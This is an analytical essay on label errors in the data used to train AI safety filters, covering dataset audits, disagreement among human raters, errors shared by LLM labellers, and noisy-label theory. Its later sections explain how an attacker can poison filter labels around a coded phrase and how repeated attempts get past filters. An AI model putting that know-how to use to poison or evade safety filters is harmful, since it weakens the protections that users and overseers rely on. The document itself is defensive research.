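The high error rates for the two Anthropic datasets are weak evidence of how accurate Anthropic's raters were. In the Harmless data, raters had only said which of two conversations was less harmful. Zhu and colleagues split the pairs and labelled the less harmful conversation "harmless", even where both were harmful. They name this as the main source of the noise. They also cut the Red-Team conversations into single exchanges and gave each one the label of the whole conversation, so an innocent opening line could be labelled "harmful".

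The estimates for toxicity can't be right for the whole collection. If 29.7% of harmless comments were labelled toxic, and harmful comments were labelled toxic even more often, at least 29.7% of all comments would have that label, but only 14% do.

A human recheck gives a better idea of the toxicity labels. In-house annotators relabelled 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 unflagged ones. They found 415 wrong labels in the flagged group and 189 in the other. Zhu and colleagues report that the algorithm caught 69% of the errors, but half of this sample consisted of flagged comments, compared with less than 5% of the full collection. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes gives

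$$0.048 \times 0.415 + 0.952 \times 0.189 \approx 0.20$$

By the in-house annotators' judgment, about 20% of the toxicity labels were wrong, roughly four times the share that the algorithm flagged. The algorithm found about a tenth of these errors, and more than half of the labels it flagged were ones the annotators considered right.

Even the 20% depends partly on how "toxic" is defined. Zhu's team counted a comment as toxic if at least 30% of the original raters had called it toxic. An annotator who agrees with the other raters, who could be as many as 70%, is therefore counted in the recheck as having found an error.

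Automated checks for wrong labels are weakest when the errors follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labelled documents rather than safety data, explains why. A model trained on labels that are consistently wrong in the same direction learns the mistake and predicts it with high confidence, so comparing its predictions with the labels doesn't reveal the errors. Comparing an example with its neighbours also fails when they all have the same wrong label.

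### Relabelling with a stronger model

For *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) gathered datasets on toxicity, sexism, privacy and attempts to hijack a chatbot, and found that many labels were based on keywords rather than the whole text. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reason about each item and propose a label, which differed from the original for 20.9% of the 48,218 texts. Of these, 9,738 went from "violation" to "acceptable" and 341 went the other way. If the published totals for each class are counts after relabelling, Gemini changed about 32% of the original "violation" labels and 2% of the "acceptable" ones.

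Keyword labelling would produce this pattern, but so would a model more lenient than the original raters. The team reviewed samples of the changes over several rounds, which can expose an obvious bias but doesn't measure Gemini's error rate. They had also mapped the categories of many datasets onto four of their own, so some of the changes probably correct a mismatch between definitions.

Gemini disagreed with 20.3% of 17,004 image labels. The team's rule was to keep every existing "violation" label, so the 2,104 changes Gemini proposed to those labels should not have taken effect. That leaves 1,353 changed labels, or 8% of the total.

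Experts can correct a model's labels, but only on the examples they see. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had the language model GLM-5.1 relabel 1.92 million examples from public safety datasets. They kept an example without further checks if the new label matched the original, and otherwise ran the model three more times. If all three runs supported the new label, experts confirmed or rejected the change. If the runs were split, the example was labeled "borderline".

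The team kept 58.46% of the examples after this filtering and 42.32% after balancing the classes and the types of risk. These figures don't show that half the original labels were wrong. Filtering removed nearly 800,000 examples, but the procedure as described drops an example only when experts reject the model's correction, and a rejection is at least as much evidence against the model as against the original label. Experts are unlikely to have reviewed that many examples, so other filters probably removed most of them. Balancing removed about 310,000 more, all of which had passed the quality check. The final share of borderline examples, 5.5%, isn't a measurement either, because the team aimed for about 5%.

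Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, relabelled 32,460 conversations from nine datasets. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic labelled each conversation independently, and the team accepted a label only if all three agreed. Trained annotators labelled the other 12,327 conversations (38%), using strict definitions and standard examples.

The 38% is the rate at which three models failed to agree fully. Full agreement was a demanding test because the models had to match on both the verdict and which of 15 categories applied, and 35% of the unsafe conversations belong to more than one category. Three models that all answered "unsafe" but listed different categories counted as disagreeing. The figure helps in planning how much human work such a project needs, but it doesn't show how many of the original labels were wrong.

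Video labels are even harder to assess. *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) examined a random sample from SafeWatch, a collection of two million videos that AI models had labelled, mostly without human review. It found several wrong labels, which shows that errors exist but not how common they are. It then kept 48,000 videos, which is 2.4% of the whole collection but around 40% of the videos it had, because only 6.05% of SafeWatch (about 121,000 videos) is public.

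Their filter keeps a video if it estimates that training on the video would reduce the model's average error on videos of the same category in a separate validation set, without increasing its average error on the whole set. The filter doesn't check whether the label is right, so although a wrongly labelled video often fails, a correctly labelled video of an unusual kind can fail too. Mistakes in the validation set also affect which videos the filter keeps.

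### Slips, unclear rules and different views

All these methods treat each item as having one right label. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues collected enough ratings to examine that assumption in *DICES Dataset* (2023). They had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. In most of the conversations, the person tried to provoke an unsafe answer. The team dropped 19 raters for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most projects.

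Safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of the raters in 34% of cases. In 30% of cases the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. Judged by the experts' labels, the raters missed many harms, whereas the errors in the *Protect* datasets seemed to be mostly false alarms. Google's ads experiment also found a wide gap between crowdworkers and experts. But the experts in DICES write the rating guidelines, so some of the gap there may arise because the raters read the guidelines differently from the people who write them.

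Oesterling and colleagues used the same ratings to look for causes of the disagreement. For each rater, they trained a small model made of readable rules, such as "unsafe if the user asks for advice and the chatbot changes the subject". They then compared its rules with those of a model trained on the experts' labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task. They were supposed to judge the chatbot's last reply, but they marked conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot responded well. Better instructions would fix this. Other raters marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy had no rule on whether such replies were acceptable, so these raters hadn't violated it.

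A third kind of disagreement was between raters of different ages or education levels. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Most millennial raters called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this unsafe, but those with a high school education or less called it safe.

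The group findings are tentative. Some groups were small (only 13 of the 104 raters were multiracial), and Oesterling's team warn against using them to predict what any individual thinks. Oesterling's team also appear to have included the 19 raters that Aroyo's team dropped, so careless rating may explain some of the patterns. Aroyo's team say more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise.

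### Soft labels and written rules

Suppose 44 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe. A majority vote labels it "safe", the same label as a conversation to which only two raters object. A soft label records the share instead, $q = 0.42$, and training minimises

$$\ell = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the filter's score. The loss is smallest when $p = q$, so the filter learns to predict what share of people would object. The developer can then decide how large a minority is enough to block something, or send contested cases to a second check. With majority labels this information is gone before training starts. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe and the overall majority did not.

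The main argument for settling disagreement by policy is that a filter has to enforce a rule, and the share of people who object is not a rule. That share depends on whom the developer recruited, and it counts careless votes the same as considered ones. Estimating it also takes many raters. If 30% of people would call a conversation unsafe, a panel of five will unanimously call it safe 17% of the time. When raters disagree because the policy is unclear, as it is about changing the subject, adding one sentence to the policy can resolve the disagreement for every future label.

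Some evidence suggests that a shared written standard helps annotators agree. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label chatbots' responses to attacks under one published safety policy. Their kappa was 0.786, compared with about 0.63 in BeaverTails, but responses to deliberate attacks may be easier to judge.

The case for a rule seems stronger when the wording is unclear, since a soft label would train the filter to reproduce the confusion. It is weaker when groups disagree, since any rule favors one side. Storing each rater's vote with the final label costs almost nothing and lets a developer change the decision later without paying for new labels. Oesterling's team suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to a model of the majority's policy. These rules can only mark items as unsafe, so adding them would catch more of what those groups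 object to, but it could only increase the number of blocks.

### How accurate are labels written by models?

Human labels are expensive. Civil Comments cost 1.5 cents per judgment. At that price, collecting ten judgments on each of its seven attributes for two million comments would cost about $2 million. Many recent safety datasets therefore use labels from language models, with only a sample checked against human labels.

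Agreement in those samples is usually good but far from perfect. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual test set, ten native speakers judged each sampled response, and their majority matched the model's label in 82.7% of cases. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o and bilingual annotators on South Asian languages. The kappa rises only to 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", count as partial agreement. *Lost in Localization* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.68 to 0.72 on text in Singlish, Singapore's form of English, but this covers only the three models chosen from six candidates on a test of just 50 examples.

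Raw agreement can overstate how well a model labels harm. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two mental health experts judged whether a chatbot counsellor's replies were harmful. A model agreed with them on 77.9% to 86.8% of replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. The model caught at least 91.5% of the replies that the experts called harmful, so it must have done worse on the harmless ones. A filter trained on its labels would probably learn to block too many harmless replies.

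Leaving out hard cases also raises the score. In *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), the majority vote of three models scored above 90% against expert labels, after the team had excluded items on which all three models gave different answers. Human labels are probably most useful for those items.

### Mistakes that models share

Voting removes errors only if the voters make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items that ask how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\bar\phi = 0.39$, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For $k$ models, the number of independent votes that carry the same information is

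$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

which for nine models gives 2.18. However many models join the panel, the number can't exceed $1/0.39$, or about 2.6.

If the nine models had made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was actually right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number with independent errors was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

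These were not safety labels, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most, so a "wrong" answer sometimes matched a large minority of the 100 people. But Kohli again found about two effective votes when the models picked the better of two chatbot answers, a task closer to judging safety.

When the correlation between models' errors is 0.39, a panel of three models is equivalent to 1.7 independent votes. Suppose two models each get 10% of safe/unsafe labels wrong, and a developer keeps only the labels on which they agree. If their errors were independent, 1.2% of the kept labels would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.39, 5.1% would be.

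Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. The study covered multiple-choice questions and résumé screening, so the size of the effect on safety labels is uncertain.

Voting among models can still help. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examined harmful posts about a US election and found that a majority vote of three models generally agreed with human raters more closely than single models did, particularly when the models came from different families. This is compatible with Kohli's result, because a vote can cancel mistakes that only one model makes but leave those the models share.

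The usual checks miss shared mistakes. Mo and colleagues had people check only the conversations on which their three models disagreed, and the DT-Guard team kept every label that their model confirmed. People could relabel a random sample of the agreed items to estimate how many errors remain. If 15 out of 300 were wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take two or three percentage points.

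## How does a wrong label become a wrong decision?

The share of wrong labels is a poor guide to how a filter will behave. A filter trained on enough labels can still make all the right decisions even if raters flip 10% of them at random. But if raters get only about 1% of the labels wrong, mostly on one kind of message, the filter may let every message of that kind through.

### From labels to scores

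Suppose raters mark a harmful item as harmless with probability $a$, and a harmless item as harmful with probability $b$. This is called class-conditional noise because the probability of a wrong label depends only on whether the item is harmful. If $a = b$, the noise is symmetric.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability that item $x$ is harmful under a careful reading of the policy. An item can get the label "harmful" in two ways. Either it is harmful and the rater gets it right, which has probability $(1-a)\,p(x)$, or it is harmless and the rater gets it wrong, which has probability $b\,(1-p(x))$. The sum is the probability of a "harmful" label:

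$$\tilde p(x) = (1-a)\,p(x) + b\,(1-p(x)) = b + (1-a-b)\,p(x)$$

*Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, derives this relation and builds its methods on it. A flexible filter trained on plenty of noisy labels ends up estimating $\tilde p$, because the labels give no separate information about $p$. With 10% symmetric noise, the ideal score is 0.9 for an item that is certainly harmful, 0.1 for one that is certainly harmless, and in between for all others.

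As long as $a + b$ is below 1, $\tilde p$ rises whenever $p$ does, so noise squeezes the scores together without changing their order. AUC depends only on that order, so the ranking with the highest possible AUC is the same for noisy labels as for clean ones. The measured AUC does fall. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove a relation that comes to

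$$\text{AUC}_{\text{noisy}} - \tfrac12 = (c_+ - c_-)\left(\text{AUC} - \tfrac12\right)$$

where $c_+$ is the share of truly harmful items among those labelled harmful, and $c_-$ is their share among those labelled harmless. With equal numbers of each class and 10% symmetric noise, $c_+ - c_-$ is 0.8. Two filters with true AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 then appear to have 0.86 and 0.82, and the better filter still comes out ahead.

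### The threshold moves

Noise preserves the order of the scores but changes their values, which matters if a developer reads them as probabilities. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. For an item with probability $p$ of being harmful, passing it has an expected loss of $9p$ and blocking it has an expected loss of $1-p$, so blocking is better when $p$ exceeds 0.1. But with 10% symmetric noise, no ideal score falls below 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore block every item with any chance of being harmful, which in practice means every item.

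To block the items with $p(x) > t$, the developer has to put the threshold on the noisy scores at

$$\tilde t = b + (1-a-b)\,t$$

For $t = 0.1$ this gives $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$.

If raters mislabel harmful and harmless items at the same rate, a filter score of 0.5 still corresponds to a true probability of 0.5, but unequal error rates shift it. If raters miss 30% of harmful items and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of $(0.5 - 0.01)/0.69$, or 0.71. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 then passes items that are 60% or 70% likely to be harmful. If the two rates are swapped, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.29, and the filter blocks many items that are probably harmless. The DICES ratings and the *Protect* datasets suggested that both patterns may occur in real data.

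Developers who choose the threshold by its false-alarm rate avoid this problem. The noise doesn't change the order of the scores, so the highest-scoring 1% of harmless items are the same as before, and the developer needs only a clean set of harmless items to find the cut-off. Noise does more damage when a system relies on the scores' actual values. With 30% symmetric noise, all ideal scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so a rule that sends items in that range to a stronger classifier would send every item.

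Guided sampling also uses the score itself. In the earlier example, guidance cut the share of unwanted images from 10% to 0.6%. With 10% symmetric noise, the classifier's scores of 0.05 and 0.95 become 0.14 and 0.86, and the unwanted share is 1.8%, three times as high. A stronger guidance weight could offset some of this increase.

Whether a developer needs to know the flip rates also depends on the measure they want to optimise. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues found in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that a developer who doesn't know the rates can still do well on AUC and on balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, but must know them to do well on F1.

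### Why rare harms suffer most

Suppose raters label 100,000 items, 1% of which are harmful. They overlook 10% of the harmful items and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Although almost 99% of the labels are right, 52% of the "harmful" labels are wrong. The precision formula for filters also applies to raters, where $a$ is the miss rate and $b$ is the false-alarm rate. Self-harm content made up 0.04% of OpenAI's sampled prompts. At that prevalence, the same raters would produce 36 correct "harmful" labels and about 1,000 wrong ones.

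With enough data, a filter can still learn to separate harmful messages from harmless ones despite these errors. The 990 wrong labels are scattered over 99,000 harmless items, so any one kind of harmless message is labelled harmful only 1% of the time, whereas a harmful kind is labelled harmful 90% of the time. The wrong labels become a problem when the developer balances the classes, as many of the teams in earlier sections did. Suppose the training set has all 1,890 items labelled harmful and an equal number drawn from those labelled harmless. It then contains 990 harmless items with the wrong label and about 1,888 with the right one. The ideal score for an ordinary harmless message rises from 0.01 to 0.34, so a threshold of 0.3 would block all such messages.

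Having a second rater check the "harmful" labels takes little work, because there are only 1,890 of them. If the second rater has the same error rates as the first and errs independently, the two agree on "harmful" for 810 harmful items and about 10 harmless ones, so almost 99% of the confirmed labels are right. The developer should leave the disputed items out of training rather than mark them harmless, since 90 of them are harmful.

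Labelling items that an earlier filter has picked out also reduces the problem. In OpenAI's active-learning experiment, 40% of the chosen items were forbidden content. At that prevalence, with the same flip rates, only 1.6% of the "harmful" labels would be wrong. The real figure would probably be higher, because many of the chosen items are hard to judge.

### The price in labels

More labels can overcome random noise, and *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) works out how many are needed. It starts with a finite list of $N$ candidate rules, one of which is right. If the labels are clean, a learner can discard any rule that contradicts even one label. With noisy labels this can eliminate the right rule, so the learner instead chooses the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

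Let $\rho$ be the rate of symmetric noise. The right rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, which happens at rate $\rho$. A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of items disagrees when it is wrong and the label is right, or when it is right and the label is wrong:

$$d(1-\rho) + (1-d)\rho = \rho + d(1-2\rho)$$

With clean labels, a rule with 5% errors disagrees with 5% more of the labels than the right rule does. With 30% noise, the difference is only 2%. The number of samples needed to detect a difference between two rates grows with the inverse square of that difference, so the noise multiplies the number of labels by

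$$\frac{1}{(1-2\rho)^2}$$

| Symmetric noise | Labels needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 25 times |

By this estimate, 1,000 labels with 30% random errors are as useful as 160 clean ones, so clean labels are the better value if each costs less than 6.25 times as much as a noisy one. At 10% noise, paying twice as much for perfect labels would waste money unless harmful examples are so scarce that the developer can't get more of them.

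Angluin and Laird's argument gives a sufficient number of labels of

$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\rho)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

for the chosen rule to have an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. Because $N$ appears inside a logarithm, a much longer list of rules takes only a few more labels. The formula is pessimistic about $\varepsilon$. Laird had already proved a better bound that grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, and *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises it.

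When a harm is rare, even a low overall noise rate can greatly increase the number of labels a developer needs. In the balanced training set from the last example, 47.6% of the items labelled harmful are harmful, against 0.1% of those labelled harmless. Charoenphakdee's team prove that noisy labels multiply the difference in balanced error between two filters by the gap between these shares, here 0.475. By the same reasoning as before, the developer needs about $1/0.475^2$, or 4.4, times as many labels. The raters got only 1.1% of the original 100,000 labels wrong, but symmetric noise of 26% in a balanced set would lead to the same increase.

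### Correcting the loss

If the developer knows the flip rates, training can allow for them. Natarajan and colleagues replace the usual loss with one that has the right average. Let $\ell_H$ be the loss if the item is harmful and $\ell_N$ the loss if it is not. The corrected losses for the two labels are

$$\tilde\ell_H = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_H - a\,\ell_N}{1-a-b} \qquad\qquad \tilde\ell_N = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_N - b\,\ell_H}{1-a-b}$$

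A harmful item is labeled "harmful" with probability $1-a$ and "harmless" with probability $a$. The corrected loss, averaged over these two cases, equals $\ell_H$, the loss a clean label would give. For harmless items, the average is likewise $\ell_N$.

For example, suppose the labels have 10% symmetric noise and the filter gives a harmful item a score of 0.9. The ordinary logarithmic loss is 0.105 if the label says "harmful" and 2.303 if it says "harmless". The corrected losses are −0.169 and 2.577. The label is right nine times out of ten, so the corrected loss averages 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label. The correction works only on average, so it needs enough examples for the small negative losses and the large positive ones to balance. As $a+b$ approaches 1, dividing by $1-a-b$ makes both corrected losses larger in magnitude and their average less stable.

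Natarajan and colleagues also prove that a simpler method works, which is to weight errors on the two labels differently. The weights should have the ratio

$$\frac{\text{weight on items labelled harmful}}{\text{weight on items labelled harmless}} = \frac{1+a-b}{1-a+b}$$

If raters overlook 30% of harmful items and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, an error on an item labelled harmful should count 1.8 times as much as one on an item labelled harmless. This makes sense because a "harmless" label from such raters is less trustworthy. The weight is the only number to set, and many training programs already have an option for it.

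A third method, the "forward" correction, converts the filter's estimate of $p$ into $\tilde p$ before comparing it with the noisy label. Like the corrected loss, it requires a change to the training loss, as *Learning from Noisy Labels with No Change to the Training Process* points out. A developer who wants to leave training alone can turn the formula round and convert each finished score into an estimate of the true probability:

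$$p(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x) - b}{1-a-b}$$

All of these methods need $a$ and $b$, or at least the right ratio of weights, and noisy labels alone don't reveal them. If 80% of the labels on some kind of message are "harmful", all the messages could be harmful with the raters missing a fifth of them, or a fifth could be harmless and the raters perfect. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2021), in *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, explain that telling such cases apart requires further assumptions. Angluin and Laird assumed that one of the rules on their list was exactly right, which let them estimate the noise rate from the smallest disagreement between any rule and the labels.

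The practical alternative is to have experts relabel a sample. In the example with 100,000 items, this quickly gives an estimate of $b$, because half of the 1,890 "harmful" labels are wrong. The other rate is much harder to estimate, because only one in about 980 items labelled harmless is really harmful. An expert who rechecked 1,000 of them would find about one harmful item.

Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates on held-out noisy data and found that misstating them usually reduced accuracy only slightly. But they measured accuracy on small datasets in which neither class was very rare. Errors in the rates matter more when the developer's threshold is low. Suppose $a$ is 10% and $b$ is 1%, and the developer wants to block anything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. The right threshold is 0.0189. A developer who takes $b$ to be zero will choose 0.009, which is below the ideal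 score of every harmless item, and will block everything.

Some losses tolerate noise without knowing its rate. Let $z$ be the filter's output, counted as positive when it agrees with the true label, and let $\ell(z)$ be the loss. A loss is called symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ always equals the same constant $K$. Under symmetric noise the average loss is then

$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(z) + \rho\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\rho)\,\ell(z) + \rho K$$

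This is the clean loss scaled down and shifted by a constant, so the same filter minimises both. Charoenphakdee and colleagues extend the result to class-conditional noise for AUC and balanced error.

The usual logarithmic loss is not symmetric. It keeps growing as the filter becomes more confident in an answer that contradicts the label, so a few wrong labels on clear cases can strongly affect what a simple filter learns. In an extreme case constructed by Long and Servedio, which Charoenphakdee and colleagues cite, random label noise leaves a classifier barely better than guessing. Linear probes therefore call for caution, because they may not be flexible enough to fit $\tilde p$. But symmetric losses are generally harder to minimise, and the resulting score doesn't give the probability of harm, so the developer can't use it to decide which cases are doubtful enough to escalate.

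### When errors gather on certain items

So far, every harmful item has had the same chance of a wrong label. Real raters make more mistakes on some items than on others. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, study what happens when item $x$ has its own flip rate $f(x)$, the same in both directions. The noisy probability is now

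$$\tilde p(x) = f(x) + (1 - 2f(x))\,p(x)$$

If the flip rate $f(x)$ is below one half for every item, $\tilde p$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is. A flexible filter with enough data and a threshold of 0.5 therefore still makes the right decisions. For any other threshold $t$, the correct cut-off is $t + f(x)(1-2t)$, which depends on the item's flip rate, so the developer would need to know that rate for every item.

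Wrong labels can also make a filter rank messages in the wrong order. Suppose a nurse's question about a lethal dose has a 2% chance of being harmful, but raters find such questions confusing and get 30% of them wrong. An openly hostile message has a 20% chance of breaking the policy, and raters get only 2% of those wrong. A filter that learned the raters' labels perfectly would score the nurse's question 0.31 and the hostile message 0.21. Any threshold that blocks the hostile message would also block the nurse's question, and more labels of the same kind won't change this.

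Menon and colleagues prove that label errors don't change the ranking if they are most frequent where $p$ is close to 0.5 and become rarer towards 0 and 1 (with a further condition if the two flip rates differ). This pattern fits mistakes on items that are borderline under the policy, but not mistakes on items that are hard only for the rater, such as bad medical advice that a doctor would recognise at once or a threat in slang the rater doesn't know.

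The worst case is an item that most raters get wrong. Angluin and Laird give an example with two items, and a version with more realistic numbers shows that even a low overall error rate can teach a filter the wrong rule. Suppose 1% of messages are coded threats, which raters mark as harmless 60% of the time, and raters mislabel 0.5% of all other messages. About 1.1% of all labels are then wrong, and the correct rule disagrees with every one of them. A rule that is correct except that it passes every coded threat disagrees with only 0.9% of the labels, because it agrees with most raters on the threats. Training will favour the second rule, and more reliably so with more data.

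Majority voting makes this worse. With one rater per message, 40% of the coded threats get the right label. Taking the majority of five independent raters lowers that to 32%, and taking the majority of 101 lowers it to about 2%. Items that most raters mislabel may be common, since the DICES experts often called a conversation "unsafe" when most raters called it "safe". If the experts are right, hiring more raters of the same kind would only confirm the wrong labels.

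### Deliberately wrong labels

An attacker who can tamper with training data will choose the most damaging errors. Suppose 40 of 1,000 labelled messages contain a certain coded phrase, and the attacker can change 20 labels, or 2%. The attacker relabels 20 of the 40 messages, marking them harmless if the phrase is harmful and harmful if it is harmless. Either way, the developer receives 20 of each label, and no algorithm can work out from these labels whether the phrase is harmful. A filter that always treats the phrase the same way will be wrong about all 40 messages, or 4% of the set, in one of the two cases. If the phrase is harmful and the set contains 50 harmful messages in all, a filter that passes those 40 misses 80% of the harmful messages.

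The error here is twice the attacker's share of the labels. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) confirms that when an attacker can choose which labels to change, and changes a share $\eta$ of them, no fixed rule can guarantee an error rate below $2\eta$.

Attackers more often have to add examples of their own, for instance by sending in false reports, without being able to choose which genuine examples they displace. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, prove that to guarantee a miss rate and a false-alarm rate both below $\varepsilon$, the share of planted examples must satisfy

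$$\eta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

This holds for almost any type of filter, however many examples and however much computation the developer has. For $\varepsilon = 5\%$ the limit is 4.8%, so planting five examples in every hundred of each class is enough to rule out the guarantee. In a set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, that is ten planted examples, which one person can easily write. The percentage is the same for larger sets, but reaching it in a set of 100,000 would take 5,000 planted examples.

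More data can overcome random flips at any rate safely below one half, but it can't reduce the error below a minimum set by the attacker's share. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) also draws this contrast. Random errors can set a minimum too if the developer trains only on harmful examples, because there are no "harmless" labels to correct a harmless item included by mistake. Kearns and Li prove that the same limit of $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ then applies to random noise, provided the developer doesn't know its exact rate.

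Blanc proves that filters that decide partly at random can halve both limits, to $\eta$ for changed labels and $\tfrac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ for planted examples. In the example of the coded phrase, such a filter would block a random half of the messages with the phrase. This lowers the average error but is a poor defence, because a blocked sender can try again. A better use of the result is to treat a score near 0.5 as a sign that the labels conflict and pass the item to a person. The worst case for fixed rules depends on a single item that turns up many times. Blanc shows that a fixed rule can do about as well as a randomised one when no item is that common. If there is such an item, a person can check it by hand.

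### Repeated tries

A filter's miss rate describes one attempt, but a user can make many. If each attempt would produce a harmful output without the filter, and the filter misses each one independently with probability $m$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - (1-m)^k$$

| Miss rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

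At the 3.9% miss rate measured for OpenAI's image generator, someone trying to get past the filter would have an even chance of succeeding within about 18 tries. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless messages will interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-message conversations.

Real attempts are rarely independent, and how this affects the risk depends on the source of the misses. If the filter misses 5% of harmful messages because it always passes one kind and always catches the rest, it will catch a message of another kind even if an attacker sends it a hundred times. But an attacker who finds the kind that passes will succeed every time, and can tell others. Label errors concentrated on one kind of content tend to produce this sort of filter. The formula may well understate the risk from an attacker who varies the attempts and learns from each failure.

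Limiting the number of tries helps with either kind of miss. A developer who suspends an account after three blocked requests gives an attacker far fewer chances, but also suspends some harmless users.

### Stacked filters

Many systems use two filters and block an item if either one objects. If each misses 5% of harmful items and their errors are independent, both miss only $0.05 \times 0.05$, or 0.25%. But two filters trained on the same labels share the errors in those labels. Suppose 2% of harmful items are of a kind that the raters consistently marked as harmless, so that both filters always pass them. For each filter to miss 5% overall, it must miss about 3.1% of the remaining items. If those misses are independent, the share that gets past both filters is

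$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.031^2 \approx 0.021$$

Together, the two filters miss 2.1%, eight times the figure for independent filters. Adding a third filter trained on the same labels would lower this only to 2.0%, because every filter trained on those labels learns to pass the same 2%. The overlap in this example amounts to a correlation of 0.39 between the two filters' errors, which happens to be the average that Kohli measured between language models on a different task.

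Using a different type of model for the second filter doesn't remove this overlap if both filters learn from the same labels. The second filter needs labels from other raters, preferably with different training or expertise, or it needs to work from the written policy instead. Even then, the developer should count the harmful test items that get past both filters instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

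The order in which the filters act also matters. If the second filter examines only what the first flagged, and the system blocks an item only when both flag it, the system produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Two independent filters that each miss 5% would together miss 9.75%. Shared errors do less harm in this arrangement, because an item that both filters miss counts only once. With the same 2% overlap as before, the combined miss rate would be 7.9%.

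## How much label noise can real filters tolerate?

Random label errors can do very little harm to a text filter trained on more than 100,000 examples. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports that flipping 30% of the labels in a large training set lowered the filter's F1 by only 2.5 points. Evidence from smaller datasets and from less random errors is much less reassuring.

### Random flips in a large dataset

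Na's filter, LeanGuard, is a language model with 395 million parameters that processes each text once and outputs scores instead of generating text. Its training set held 127,465 examples, each with three labels: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. Na flipped each label at random with a fixed probability, trained the filter, and tested it on 13 public test sets. The score is the average of three F1s, one for each kind of label, on a scale of 0 to 100. Na ran the same test on T5-base, an older model with 220 million parameters.

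| Labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5-base |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5-base lost about 1.6. The two models differ in size, design and earlier training, so the table can't show which difference made LeanGuard less sensitive to wrong labels. With 10% of its labels flipped, LeanGuard still matched GuardReasoner-1B (82.05), a guard model that writes out its reasoning and was trained on the same examples without added label errors.

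Much of this tolerance probably comes from having more data than the filter needed. When Na trained LeanGuard on a quarter of the examples with no flips, it scored 81.43, almost the same as with all the examples and 20% flips. Under the rule from the theory of random flips, 20% noise should do as much harm as losing about 64% of the labels, which is close to the 75% left out here. LeanGuard could tolerate such a loss because its score had almost stopped improving with more data.

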